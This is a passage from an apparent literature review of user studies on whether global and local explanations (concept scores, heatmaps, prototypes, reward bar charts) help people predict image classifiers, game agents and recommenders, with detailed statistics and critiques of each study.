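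The network can also be poor at detecting the concepts in an explanation. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognise concepts from a network's activations and compared them with a scene classifier. They measured average precision, which is how well a classifier ranks images that contain something above images that do not, and adjusted it for how common each concept or scene is. The median was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. One method explained "bathroom" by toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom". A person who sees a toilet and counts it as evidence may wrongly assume that the network can detect toilets.

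### Do plain examples teach as much?

A global explanation may also add little because people can learn the same thing from photos labelled with the model's answers. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022). They invented two animals built from blocks, "Peeky" and "Stretchy", which differ in the position of their legs. They also made colour and block shape correlate with species in the training images, so that the network would learn to use them. Background and posture were unrelated to species.

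They then checked what the network had learnt by changing one attribute at a time. Changing the legs reversed its answer in 41.7% of cases, colour in 7.1%, block shape in 3.9% and background in 2.6%. Changes in block shape pushed the output in a consistent direction, while changes in background had random effects, a difference that the similar reversal rates don't show.

Of the 240 people who completed the main study, 192 remained after the researchers excluded those who gave careless or confused answers. One group saw a grid of 50 images sorted by how confidently the network had called them Peeky or Stretchy. Another saw concepts extracted by a method similar to CRAFT, each illustrated by five images with the relevant regions highlighted. Participants then judged whether each attribute was relevant to the network.

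| Attribute | Relevant to the network? | Correct with sorted images | Correct with concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Yes | 85.9% | 45.8% |
| Colour | Yes | 59.2% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | Yes | 93.0% | 32.2% |
| Background | No | 95.8% | 18.6% |
| Posture | No | 70.4% | 32.2% |
| All five | | 80.8% | 32.2% |

Someone who answered "relevant" every time would score 60%, almost twice the score of the people shown concepts. Their written comments suggest why they were confused. Many expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and consistently, but the highlighting often covered the whole animal. Colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so a highlighted region cannot show which of them matters. But such confusion should pull scores towards 50%, so it doesn't explain why they fell so far below that.

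Sixt and colleagues predicted before collecting the data that concepts would do worse, and they designed the images to be hard for methods that highlight regions. Even the five concepts they selected correlated only weakly with the network's output (0.21 to 0.34). Clearer, named concepts, like those in the zebra study, might have done much better. Participants had to identify relevant attributes, not predict outputs, so the result is only indirect evidence about simulatability.

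Ramaswamy and colleagues did measure prediction. Their group with eight concepts scored 4.8 points higher than the group with example images. With 25 people in each group and the reported spread in scores, a rough 95% interval for this difference runs from −10 to +20 points. The study therefore does not show that concepts beat examples, though a large advantage is still possible.

Learning from examples cannot explain the zebra result, because the group without explanations saw the network's answers for only three practice photos. In the husky and leaf tasks, global concepts improved predictions even though everyone studied labelled examples, so examples don't always make concepts redundant.

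### What if the scores are wrong?

If the concept weights are wrong, people who follow them carefully will make mistakes even if they detect every concept correctly. TCAV, for instance, can rate a concept as important when the network ignores it.

Kumar and Ahuja tested seven methods that extract concepts automatically, including CRAFT. For each class, they multiplied the amount of each concept in an image by the concept's importance and added up the results. They then compared these totals with the network's outputs. To check the test, they also ran it on a perfect explanation, taken from the weights of the network's last layer, which got a perfect score, and on random explanations, which scored badly. An older test gave even random importances a perfect score because its calculation ignored the importances.

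One of Kumar and Ahuja's measures is the share of the total probability that the explanation assigns to the wrong classes. It is 0 when the explanation reproduces the network's probabilities exactly and close to 1 when the two hardly overlap. On a ResNet50 that sorts photos into the classes of the Caltech-101 dataset, the best method scored 0.195. CRAFT scored 0.878, about the same as a completely random explanation (0.883). They conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful to the network.

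This problem is less serious for predicting the network's top answer. The class with the highest total under CRAFT was the network's top-1 prediction for 90.6% of the images, compared with 1.3% for the random explanation. CRAFT's totals evidently usually rank the right class first but give it far too little probability. A reader who detected every concept exactly as the network does, and could do the sums for every class, would therefore predict the network's answer correctly about nine times in ten. The test may also be unfair to CRAFT, whose importance scores are shares of variance and were not designed as multipliers, although readers might well use them that way.

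One reason Kumar and Ahuja give for the poor scores is that most of the methods find a class's concepts using only images of that class, so the concepts may describe images of other classes badly. A global explanation of "zebra" could then be accurate for zebras but misleading for an unusual image, such as one of a striped sofa.

The pictures used to define the concepts can also change an explanation. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene classifier with two collections of labelled photos. The main concepts for "hockey arena" included grandstand, goal and ice rink with one collection, but were plaything and road with the other. They also trained CAVs for 32 concepts on each collection. The CAVs detected their concepts well, but the two CAVs for the same concept pointed in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1.

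We don't know whether wrong scores contributed to the zebra result. The local scores came from the same CAVs and did help people, but that doesn't show the CAVs were sound. The local scores may have helped by revealing the network's answer, which they could do even with poor CAVs. Kumar and Ahuja had no human participants and did not test ICS, and nobody has compared how well people predict with accurate versus deliberately inaccurate global scores.

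### Do people draw the right conclusion?

An accurate explanation can also mislead people. Methods such as CRAFT illustrate a concept with pictures, and viewers have to work out what the pictures have in common. If every picture of "danger" shows the same stretch of railway, the network may be relying on the location. A viewer who dismisses the location as irrelevant will not expect the network to fail elsewhere.

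In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) studied how people react to such repetition. Fifty-nine participants evaluated a simulated AI that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. On each of 128 trials, they saw a photo, the AI's decision and five more photos that had supposedly activated the AI in a similar way. These five could match the original or vary in the person's distance from the tracks, the direction they faced, what they were doing and the background. If a feature stayed the same in all five, the AI had used it. Participants then rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100.

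| Feature | Average rating when it stayed the same | Average rating when it varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

An AI that relies on the background deserves a lower rating because it may fail in a new place, but participants did not rate it lower. When the five photos showed people at varying distances from the tracks, participants even preferred the background to stay the same. Only five of the 59 participants rated the AI at least five points higher when the background varied, although an instruction video had warned everyone that pictures can be too similar.

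Müller and Klausing suggest that participants may have answered the easier question of whether a feature matters for danger, instead of whether the AI was using it. People who did this when predicting the AI's output would ignore the background, regardless of the explanation. But the study measured approval, not prediction, so some participants may have noticed that the AI used the background and not minded.

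How an explanation presents the background probably matters. Müller and Klausing note that concept explanations did help people discover a bias in earlier studies, where the pictures usually isolated a single feature. CRAFT's crops can do this by showing a patch of snow without the animal. Participants in the zebra study were also told in words that grassy backgrounds favoured "zebra", so this kind of misreading probably didn't cause the study's result.

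### Images far from the average

Schrouff and colleagues suggest that the global explanation was at a disadvantage because their study included many edge cases. The explanation is an average over a class, so the less an image resembles a typical zebra photo, the less the average shows about what the network detected in it.

However, a global explanation is most accurate on typical photos, where it adds little because always guessing "zebra" already works for nearly all of them.

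The results for different sets of images give this idea some support. On the 19 images that the network got right and the 11 that it got wrong, people with the global explanation were exactly as accurate as people without it. The whole difference came from the ten images that participants found hard to label, where accuracy was 58% with the global explanation and 65% without. People who cannot agree whether an animal is a zebra probably also disagree about how striped or horse-like it is, so they calculate their weighted totals from unreliable values.

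A seven-point difference on ten images is less than one image per person. If the reported spread is a standard deviation, the difference is about 2.4 times its standard error, which is suggestive but not strong evidence for one of three comparisons on so few images. The overall loss recalculated from the three sets is also only 0.7 images out of 40, compared with 1.6 in the reported totals. Nobody has tested the edge-case idea directly by comparing the same groups on typical and unusual images.

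### Where global concepts did help

Global concepts alone raised accuracy in two of the three tasks set by Fel and colleagues, so they can help despite these obstacles. The results plausibly differ because some tasks depend on knowing the concepts' weights and others on judging whether the network detected the concepts. Few people would guess that a network tells huskies from wolves by the snow or grass behind them, so they learn something from the weights. Once they know this, they can see snow about as well as the network can. In the zebra study, people learned mainly that animals and stripes matter, which most would have assumed anyway. The hard part was judging whether the network had detected them in awkward photos, and the explanation didn't help with that.

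Fel and colleagues' participants could also correct their own detection, because they saw new images with the network's answers in every session. Someone who overestimated how well the network detected a feature could notice the mistake. Participants also saw crops of each concept instead of a verbal description. In a separate experiment, Fel and colleagues asked people to find the one crop out of five that came from a different concept, and took the results as evidence that the concepts are coherent to people. Picking out a mismatched crop is easier than finding the concept in a full photo, but the results do suggest that people can learn what a CRAFT concept looks like.

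The leaf and fox tasks fit this explanation less well. Leaf veins are harder to judge than snow, yet global concepts helped on the leaf task. They did not help on the fox task. It is unclear whether people misunderstood the concepts, failed to find them in the photos or received the wrong ones, because Fel and colleagues recorded only people's predictions of the label.

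## When do per-image explanations help people anticipate a classifier's errors?

People who have only a global explanation must guess what the network detected in a given photo, which a local explanation is meant to show them. Local explanations should help most when the network is wrong, because what people see in the photo is then a poor guide to the network's answer. In the zebra study, however, the improvement in people's predictions for photos the network got wrong was not statistically significant.

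Many other studies gave people local explanations, usually heatmaps, without global ones. Their results are hard to compare because they set people three different tasks:

| Task | What the person knows | What the person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the output | The photo | What the network will answer |
| Judging a known output | The photo and the network's answer | Whether the answer is right |
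| Guessing the wrong label | The photo, its true label and the fact that the network got it wrong | What the network answered instead |

Strictly speaking, people anticipate an error only when they predict the network's output before seeing it. Judging whether a known output is correct is closer to everyday use, but people who recognise the object can do this without an explanation, so an explanation matters only when they are unsure. Asking people who know the network has made a mistake to guess which wrong label it chose tests whether they understand what kind of mistake it makes.

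### Predicting the output on a new image

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with a technical background whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 photos. For every photo, participants could study 12 similar training images along with the network's results. The network had correctly detected the animal in six of these images, missed it in three, and given a false alarm in three. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps for the 12 examples. Nobody saw a heatmap for the photo they were asked about, so the heatmaps could not reveal the answer.

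People with heatmaps predicted 60.7% of the outputs correctly, compared with 55.1% for people without them (p = 0.045). Both groups did worse than someone who always answered "yes", who would have scored 71% because the network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photos.

The paper's detailed figures suggest that the gain came almost entirely from the network's errors. Alqaraawi and colleagues report accuracy on errors for all participants and, in their conclusion, slightly higher figures that seem to describe the group with heatmaps. If each group had 32 people, the other values follow by subtraction, and they match the reported totals:

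| | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detections (6 photos) | 79% | 80% |
| Missed animals (4 photos) | 30% | 44% |
| False alarms (4 photos) | 45% | 49% |
| All 14 photos | 55.1% | 60.7% |

On the eight errors together, people's accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, which is less than one extra photo per person. They were still wrong more often than right on these photos because they overestimated the network. Across both groups, 67% of predictions were that the network would be right, but it was right on only 43% of the photos. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that their design does not support firm conclusions about particular kinds of error.

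The heatmaps changed what people noticed. When participants listed the features they thought the network used, 84% of those named by the heatmap group were things a heatmap can mark, such as ears or legs, compared with 55% without heatmaps. But heatmaps may draw attention away from properties of the whole image, such as contrast, that can also affect a network. They also don't show how much the "cat" score would fall if the nose were missing. Alqaraawi and colleagues therefore recommend combining heatmaps with a global measure such as TCAV.

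### Judging whether a known output is right

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 lay people a photo, the network's label and its confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some participants saw nothing else. Others also saw a heatmap (one of two kinds), a map made without the network that highlighted the most eye-catching object, or the three training images from the predicted class most similar to the photo.

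The network got a third of the test images right and a third wrong. These were all ordinary photos. The rest were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered almost invisibly to make the network fail, so the label was wrong about two thirds of the time.

| What people saw besides the photo, label and confidence | Correct judgments, everyday ImageNet classes | Correct judgments, dog breeds |
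|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Object map unrelated to the network | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On everyday classes, people did significantly better with the training images than with Grad-CAM, and about as well with the heatmaps as with the map unrelated to the network. In a small follow-up, 11 machine-learning researchers also did better with training images (76.7% correct) than with Grad-CAM (68.0%). On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with either extremal perturbation or the training images than with no explanation. They also did slightly worse with Grad-CAM, but that difference was not significant.

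Explanations might help most where people know least, and *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) supports a version of this idea for text. It found that explanations of sentiment classifiers added almost nothing to what people could already judge for themselves, whereas explanations reliably improved decisions about which texts were deceptive. The dog breeds are a counter-example. Most participants could not tell similar breeds apart, so they had much to gain, but they also could not check whether an explanation supported the label.

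Explanations made of concepts can also increase people's agreement with a model. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2026) studied concept bottleneck models. These models first predict a list of concepts and then calculate the answer from them. In one experiment, 104 people played blackjack with advice from such a model. Some saw only the suggested move, while others also saw concepts such as the total of their cards.

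| | Agreement with the model | Correct moves |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model, advice only | 79.8% | 84.6% |
| Accurate model, advice and concepts | 84.5% | 91.0% |
| Less accurate model, advice only | 70.4% | 78.1% |
| Less accurate model, advice and concepts | 73.9% | 81.4% |

Across both models, the gains in agreement and in correct moves had p-values of 0.036 and 0.042 in one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the expected direction. Two-tailed tests would probably not have been significant. The concepts may have helped people recognise good advice, or they may have made people more likely to follow advice that was usually good. Knowing how often people followed the model when it was wrong would help distinguish these explanations.

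Furby and colleagues also asked 12 dermatology experts to diagnose ten skin images with help from a model that was right on seven of them. All the experts saw the concepts and could change their values to see how the diagnosis responded. They agreed with the model's original diagnosis 81.8% of the time on images where they changed nothing, and 65.6% of the time where they changed something. The second figure is closer to the model's 70% accuracy on these images. Furby and colleagues conclude that changing concepts helps people adjust their trust, but the experts may have changed concepts mainly when they already doubted the diagnosis.

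*Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports a more favourable result. Thirty-two people looked at product photos, judged whether a model's prediction was right and rated its explanation. With the paper's concept method, people rated the explanation helpful but misjudged the prediction in only 3.1% of responses, the lowest share among three methods. But this measure also depends on the model's accuracy, because even people who accept every prediction will rarely be misled by a model that is almost never wrong.

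### Why a convincing heatmap can make people accept a wrong answer

In one of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, the network mislabels a bee-eater as a lorikeet, another kind of bird, and the heatmap marks the bee-eater. A viewer who checks whether the network looked in the right place will conclude that it did, and may accept the label. But heatmaps often mark the main object whether the label is right or wrong, so this one suggests only that the network used the bird to choose its label.

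*HIVE* shows how weak this evidence can be. In one of its studies, people saw bird photos with Grad-CAM heatmaps for the network's predictions, but not the names of the predicted species. They believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones, so they were only 1.08 times as likely to believe a correct prediction as a wrong one.

Suppose the network is right on 75% of photos, so the odds that it is right are 3 to 1. By Bayes' rule, a convincing heatmap multiplies those odds by 1.08, which raises them to 3.24 to 1, or about 76%. The viewer has learnt very little about whether the answer is right, but may feel that the heatmap has confirmed it.

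These figures do not prove that the heatmaps caused people to believe wrong predictions, because *HIVE* had no group without explanations. Such a group would have had nothing to judge, since the species names were hidden. Nguyen and colleagues did have a comparison group, and found that people with explanations tended to accept more labels. The exception was people shown an object map unrelated to the network, who rejected more. This may be because a heatmap for a given label marks whatever best supports that label, even if the support is weak, while the object map marks the same thing whatever the label, so a mismatch between label and map is easier to see.

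A heatmap also cannot mark a feature that is missing from the image. For example, bee-eaters lack the blue and orange pattern that lorikeets have. People who saw three photos of lorikeets could notice the difference, but highlighting part of the bee-eater photo could not show it.

A similar problem occurs with language models. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations that were better at convincing people an answer was correct also made them worse at detecting wrong answers. A plain confidence score may be a better guide. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of heatmap studies, found that confidence scores helped people agree with the model more when its confidence was higher, but heatmaps did not.

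Whether accepting more labels helps or hurts people's accuracy depends on how often the network is right. If an explanation made people accept 10 percentage points more of both right and wrong labels, their accuracy would rise by 6 points with a network that is right 80% of the time (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10). It would fall by about 3 points if the network were right only a third of the time, as in Nguyen and colleagues' test.

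This may be why their results changed when they left out the adversarial images and weighted the others by how often they occur in practice. On dog breeds, the training images went from harming accuracy to giving the highest accuracy, 82.9%. A simple rule that accepts a label whenever the network's confidence is at least 50% scored 81.1%. On everyday classes, people with heatmaps scored two to four points higher than people with only the label and confidence. But the unrelated object map gave a similar gain, so the improvement probably didn't come from understanding the network.

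### Guessing which wrong label the model gave

In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) showed online workers photos that a network had misclassified, along with their true labels. The workers had to pick the network's wrong answer from five options, four of them drawn at random from the other ImageNet classes. Some workers also saw five heatmaps made with three methods.

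The heatmaps lowered accuracy from 81% to 73% in a first experiment and from 73% to 63% in a second, which used the same photos for both groups and kept the workers separate. This happened even though the heatmaps explained the very answer that people were trying to guess. Shen and Huang also sorted the errors by their probable cause:

| Probable cause of the error | Experiment 1: without → with heatmaps | Experiment 2: without → with heatmaps |
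|---|---|---|
| The network used only part of the object | 76% → 77% | 52% → 57% |
| It labelled another object in the photo | 77% → 83% | 71% → 74% |
| The two classes look alike | 87% → 71% | 84% → 66% |
| It relied on the context | 75% → 54% | 59% → 41% |
| The "true" label was itself wrong | 78% → 71% | 77% → 67% |

The losses on look-alikes and context were significant in both experiments, while the small gains in the top two rows were not. The random options made look-alikes easy to guess without help, since people could choose whatever most resembled the true object. Heatmaps may have made them doubt this good strategy. If the other options had all been look-alikes, the heatmaps might have done less harm.

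In a related test, *HIVE* showed people four Grad-CAM heatmaps for the same bird photo, one for each of four possible species, and asked them which species was correct and which the network had predicted. On photos that the network got wrong, the heatmaps helped people identify the network's answer but did not help them identify the correct species. They chose the network's answer 53.6% of the time and the correct species 26.4% of the time, when guessing would give 25%.

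### When the cue is in a distinct place

Heatmaps seem most likely to help when the cue that misleads the network is in a different part of the image from the object. In the husky and wolf task, heatmaps helped people learn to predict a network that relied on the background. Shen and Huang's results on photos with several objects also fit this idea, but only weakly.

Their photos with context errors are a counter-example, because heatmaps made people about 20 points worse. In one photo, a bathroom led the network to answer "shower curtain" although no curtain was visible. The cue was the whole scene, so heatmaps that mark parts of it may have distracted people from the rest.

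Even people who can see the cue may not act on it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. One classifier had learnt to rely on the background, and the heatmaps showed this. Participants' median willingness to recommend it, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), was 2 or 3, depending on the type of heatmap, compared with 3 or 4 for a normal classifier. Most participants noticed that the heatmap did not mark what they expected, but some still recommended the classifier. They rejected a classifier trained on wrong labels more firmly, mainly because its answers looked wrong. Judging a whole model is different from all three tasks above.

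### When the explanation identifies what the network detected

A heatmap marks an area of the image, but people have to work out what the network responded to there. Kim and colleagues asked 50 online workers to judge from heatmaps which concept mattered more to a network. The workers were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

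Some people can work out which feature a classifier uses from a heatmap that shows only where the feature is. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, had 200 people predict how a simulated AI would classify wavy curves. A peak at one point meant class A and a valley there meant class B, but the curves also had many irrelevant peaks and valleys. A heatmap marked the relevant section without showing the class. With fully accurate heatmaps, people predicted 69% of the outputs correctly on average. Some did very well and others stayed near chance (50%), and only 14 of 51 could describe the rule. When the heatmap overlapped the relevant section by only 70%, average accuracy fell to 54%. The simulated AI made no errors, so the study tested how well people predict outputs in general, not errors in particular.

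Showing people what the network detected is not always enough either. Nguyen and colleagues showed people training images of the predicted class, but with dogs, these often showed a breed almost identical to the true one. *HIVE* also tested ProtoPNet, which compares photos with prototypes as ProtoTree does. People who saw the matches still believed 53.6% of its wrong predictions. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* objects that *HIVE* hid the numbers that such models use to weigh the matches, so the full explanation might have worked better. Explanations of this kind can expose an error only if people can see that the match is poor.

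### When learners see errors as well as successes

People who study only a network's correct answers have little chance to learn where it fails. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't You See My Neighbor?*, had 149 people predict whether a classifier would label photos as related to baseball. Each of the three rounds had 20 photos, six of which the classifier got wrong. Participants learnt the classifier's answer after each prediction. From the second round on, one group also saw the four images that the classifier treated as most similar to each photo.

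In the last round, the group that saw similar images correctly predicted 14.3 of the classifier's 20 answers, compared with 12.8 for the group without them. Always expecting the classifier to be right would have given 14, so the group with similar images did only slightly better than this, and the other group did worse despite getting feedback on errors. The gain may also be partly due to the similar images revealing the classifier's answer, since people did better when more of these images belonged to the class it chose.

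The similar images helped people predict the network's answer, but they also made people worse at labelling the photos correctly. People's own accuracy fell from about 99% to about 93%.

The study by Alqaraawi and colleagues is another counter-example. Half of the examples participants studied were errors, but they predicted fewer than half of the errors in the test. The heatmaps for animals the network missed were nearly blank, so participants could see that the network had failed but had little indication of why. None of these studies compared people who saw errors with people who saw only successes, so the benefit of seeing errors is plausible but untested.

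### When the explanation covers the concept behind the error

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) had 200 people rate dog-breed classifiers on the five-point scale from the 2020 study. Some classifiers relied on an artificial cue (a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) that the researchers had added to one class of training images. The researchers told only one of the two groups of participants about possible cues.

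| Median rating of classifiers that relied on a cue | Not told about cues | Told about cues |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had TCAV scores and knew about the possible cues clearly rejected the faulty classifiers. TCAV is a global explanation, but any explanation with a fixed list of concepts can miss a cue that isn't on the list. When Adebayo and colleagues compared TCAV scores for ordinary concepts in medical images, a network that relied on a hospital tag looked no different from a normal one. The fault became visible only when they tested the tag itself. Likewise, someone who reads scores for six concepts in one photo can't see directly whether the classifier relies on a seventh.

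*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some explanations may reveal cues that nobody anticipated. However, it proposes a way to score explanation methods, and people may still overlook a cue that an explanation reveals.

Heatmaps cover every pixel, including any tag, but people who knew about the cues still did not reject the faulty classifiers, so coverage alone is not enough. One difficulty is false alarms, since a heatmap can partly match the tag even when the network ignores it. On X-rays of hands, Adebayo and colleagues scored this match on a scale where 1 is perfect. The scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.81 for networks that relied on the tag and from 0.46 to 0.61 for networks that ignored it. A different problem was that a network's reliance on blur was hard to detect, even when the researchers tested for it directly with TCAV.

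In the skin study by Furby and colleagues, when experts changed concept values, the list of concepts usually became more accurate, but the model's diagnoses mostly did not. A doctor who sees that a model has missed a concept therefore cannot assume that this caused the wrong diagnosis. They also need to know how much the concept counts towards the diagnosis.

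## Does combining the two kinds help with other models and tasks?

Neither the zebra study nor the CRAFT experiment had a group that saw only local explanations, so they could not show whether combining global and local explanations works better than either alone. A full test needs one group with only global explanations, one with only local explanations and one with both. Studies of game-playing programs and recommender systems come closer to this design, but most did not ask people to predict an output, and their global explanations did not always list what influences the model.

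### Game-playing agents and their rewards

An agent in this research is a program that takes a series of actions, such as moving Pacman through a maze, and learns by trial and error which ones bring the most reward. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) tested whether people could work out which rewards most influenced the agents' actions in Pacman and in a driving game.

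Their local explanation breaks down a number called the Q-value, which is the agent's estimate of the total reward that will follow an action. The agents in the study estimated a separate Q-value for each source of reward and added them up. In the driving game,

Q(faster) = Q from speeding up + Q from changing lanes + Q from keeping right.

If these parts were 6, 2 and 1, a bar chart would show that speed accounts for most of the total of 9.

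The global explanation is a summary of situations in which the agent's choice matters most. For the driving game, a situation's importance is the highest Q-value of any available action minus the lowest. A situation where the best action has a Q-value of 9 and the worst has 1 has an importance of 8 and may enter the summary, while one with values of 9 and 8 probably won't.

Each bar chart belongs to a particular situation, so Septon and colleagues had to choose situations even for the local-only group. They drew these at random from the agent's play. The group with both explanations saw bar charts for the important situations. The global-only group saw the important situations without bar charts, and a baseline group saw random situations without bar charts. For each pair of rewards, participants said which one the agent prioritized, or that it was indifferent.

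After exclusions, the driving study had 127 participants and the Pacman study had 159. In both games, people with only the bars did significantly better than people with only the summary. People with only the summary beat the baseline in Pacman (p = 0.002) but not in the driving game. Overall, people with both did not do better than people with only the bars in either game.

Septon and colleagues think the combination did help when an agent's priorities were close together, and they give two examples:

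| Share of correct answers | Baseline | Global only | Local only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving agent with a slight preference for speed over lane changes | 18% | 26% | 44% | 55% |
| Pacman agent with a slight preference for blue ghosts over normal pills | 12% | 30% | 20% | 31% |

These examples are weak evidence. In the driving game, the 11-point advantage over the bars alone is only about 1.2 times its standard error. In Pacman, the combination was no better than the summary alone, and 31% is about what random guessing among three answers would give.

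The large benefit of the bars also needs some caution, because the format may explain part of it. People without bars watched short videos, whereas people with bars saw still images. Septon and colleagues add that the bars may have suited the task too well, since participants had to say which reward counted most and the bars displayed almost exactly that.

### Game-playing agents and heatmaps

A less direct local explanation did not help as much. In the earlier study *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) showed 133 people videos of three Pacman agents. Some people saw important moments and others saw randomly chosen ones. About half of each group also saw a green heatmap of the pixels that most influenced each move.

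In one task, participants picked the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy, such as ghosts or power pills. In the other, they chose which of two agents they would want to play on their behalf, and they earned a bonus for picking the better player.

| | Random moments | Random moments and heatmaps | Important moments | Important moments and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for picking the right objects | 1.5 | 0.73 | 2.5 | 2.55 |
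| Correct choices between agents | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |

Adding heatmaps to the important moments changed almost nothing. With random moments, the heatmaps may have helped people choose between agents (p = 0.062), but people who saw them did worse at picking objects. Huber and colleagues tested only whether heatmaps improved object picking (p = 0.965). A test for harm would have given a p-value of about 0.035, although they had not predicted harm.

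The only sign that the two explanations complement each other is in participants' written descriptions of the agents' strategies. When participants saw important moments, their descriptions scored 2.13 with heatmaps and 1.50 without (p = 0.088). The heatmaps seem to have helped people notice that the agents relied mostly on the area around Pacman, while the important moments revealed the agents' goals.

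Participants rarely mentioned the heatmaps when they justified their answers. Some found the green areas hard to follow in a moving video. In pilot studies, some people took widely spread highlighting as a sign that the agent was good and considered a lot of information, when it had not yet learnt what was important. People with training in AI may have read the heatmaps better. When shown important moments, they averaged 2.5 correct choices out of three with heatmaps and 1.6 without, but these averages come from groups of four and five people.

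Huber and colleagues had no local-only group, because choosing which situations to explain already conveys global information. The choice of images does the same in studies that show explanations only during learning. People learn something about the classifier from a set of husky photos that all contain snow, even without concept maps, so the choice of photos may matter as much as the maps.

### Several explanations of one prediction

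For text and tables, Hase and Bansal tested whether different explanations of the same prediction work better together. Their models judged whether a sentence from a film review was positive and whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They compared four methods and a combination:

- LIME lists up to five features of the input with a weight for each.
- Anchor gives a rule, such as a word whose presence makes the prediction very likely.
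- Decision Boundary shows a series of small edits that reverses the prediction.
- Prototype shows a similar known example and the features that make it similar.
- Composite combines all four.

The participants were 32 students with some background in computer science or statistics. They predicted a model's output before and after seeing explanations, both for new inputs and for edited versions of inputs whose output they already knew. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the same answers grouped by type of data and again by type of test.

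| | Tables | Text | New inputs | Edited inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3 | +1.0 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +5.0 | +1.7 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Decision Boundary | +5.3 | −1.9 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Prototype | +1.7 | +3.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Composite | +0.3 | +3.8 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these 20 changes are statistically significant: LIME on tables (p = 0.014) and Prototype on edited inputs (p = 0.032). If no method had any effect, 20 tests would still produce about one significant result on average. Practice could also have contributed to the changes, since everyone predicted the model's output on the same inputs twice and no group repeated the task without explanations.

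Composite included the LIME explanation, but on tabular data it raised accuracy by only 0.3 points, compared with 11.3 for LIME alone. The extra material may have distracted people from the LIME explanation. The difference could also be due to chance, since a rough 95% interval runs from Composite being 25 points worse than LIME alone to 3 points better.

In one of the paper's examples, several explanations failed to show that an edit would change the model's answer. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. When "bittersweet" was changed to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid", the model's answer became negative. Anchor's rule relied on "bittersweet", so it did not apply after the edit. LIME gave all three replaced words tiny weights, which suggested that the answer would stay the same. Participants, each using one of the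 five methods, got only 7 of 13 predictions right.

All four parts of Composite explain single inputs, so this study did not test combining global and local explanations. A global list of words the model treats as negative might have helped with "devoid", which was not in the original sentence.

*Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) combined two global explanations instead. In its main study, 340 people worked with models that classified wines or mushrooms by six attributes. Participants saw a weight for each attribute, a decision tree of if-then rules, or a hybrid that alternated between the two. Weights helped most with wine, where the attributes had roughly linear effects, and rules helped most with mushrooms, where the effects were nonlinear.

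People predicted significantly less accurately when they had to recall the rules than when they could read them. There was no such drop with the weights. A global explanation can therefore help people predict well while it stays on screen but do badly in a study that withholds explanations at test, even if people understood it when they saw it.

### Recommender systems

*Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems* (Radensky, Downey and colleagues, 2021) compared global, local and combined explanations for a system that recommends computer-science papers. The global explanation listed the 80 terms with the largest weights in the system's model. The local explanation gave two to four terms for one paper, chosen mainly by multiplying each term's weight by its prominence in that paper. This calculation is much like that of a concept explanation that multiplies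 the importance of "striped" by how striped an image is.

In an exploratory study with 30 researchers, people with both explanations felt more able to say how the system should improve than people with only the global one (p = 0.015) or only the local one (p = 0.030). Neither difference was significant after correcting for the number of tests. A second study with 30 researchers used a similar question and found no significant difference.

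The second study also included a small prediction test, in which participants ranked three new papers as they thought the system would. The system had wrongly ranked one relevant paper low, and an answer counted as correct if the participant put that paper last. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the three kinds of explanation. But with one ranking per condition and so few people, the study could have detected only a very large difference.

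On one of the two topics, people with both explanations took longer to do this ranking than people with only the global one. They were also slower than the other two groups at judging which recommendations were relevant. In a follow-up with time limits, no kind of explanation clearly led to better judgments, so the delay may not matter much in practice.

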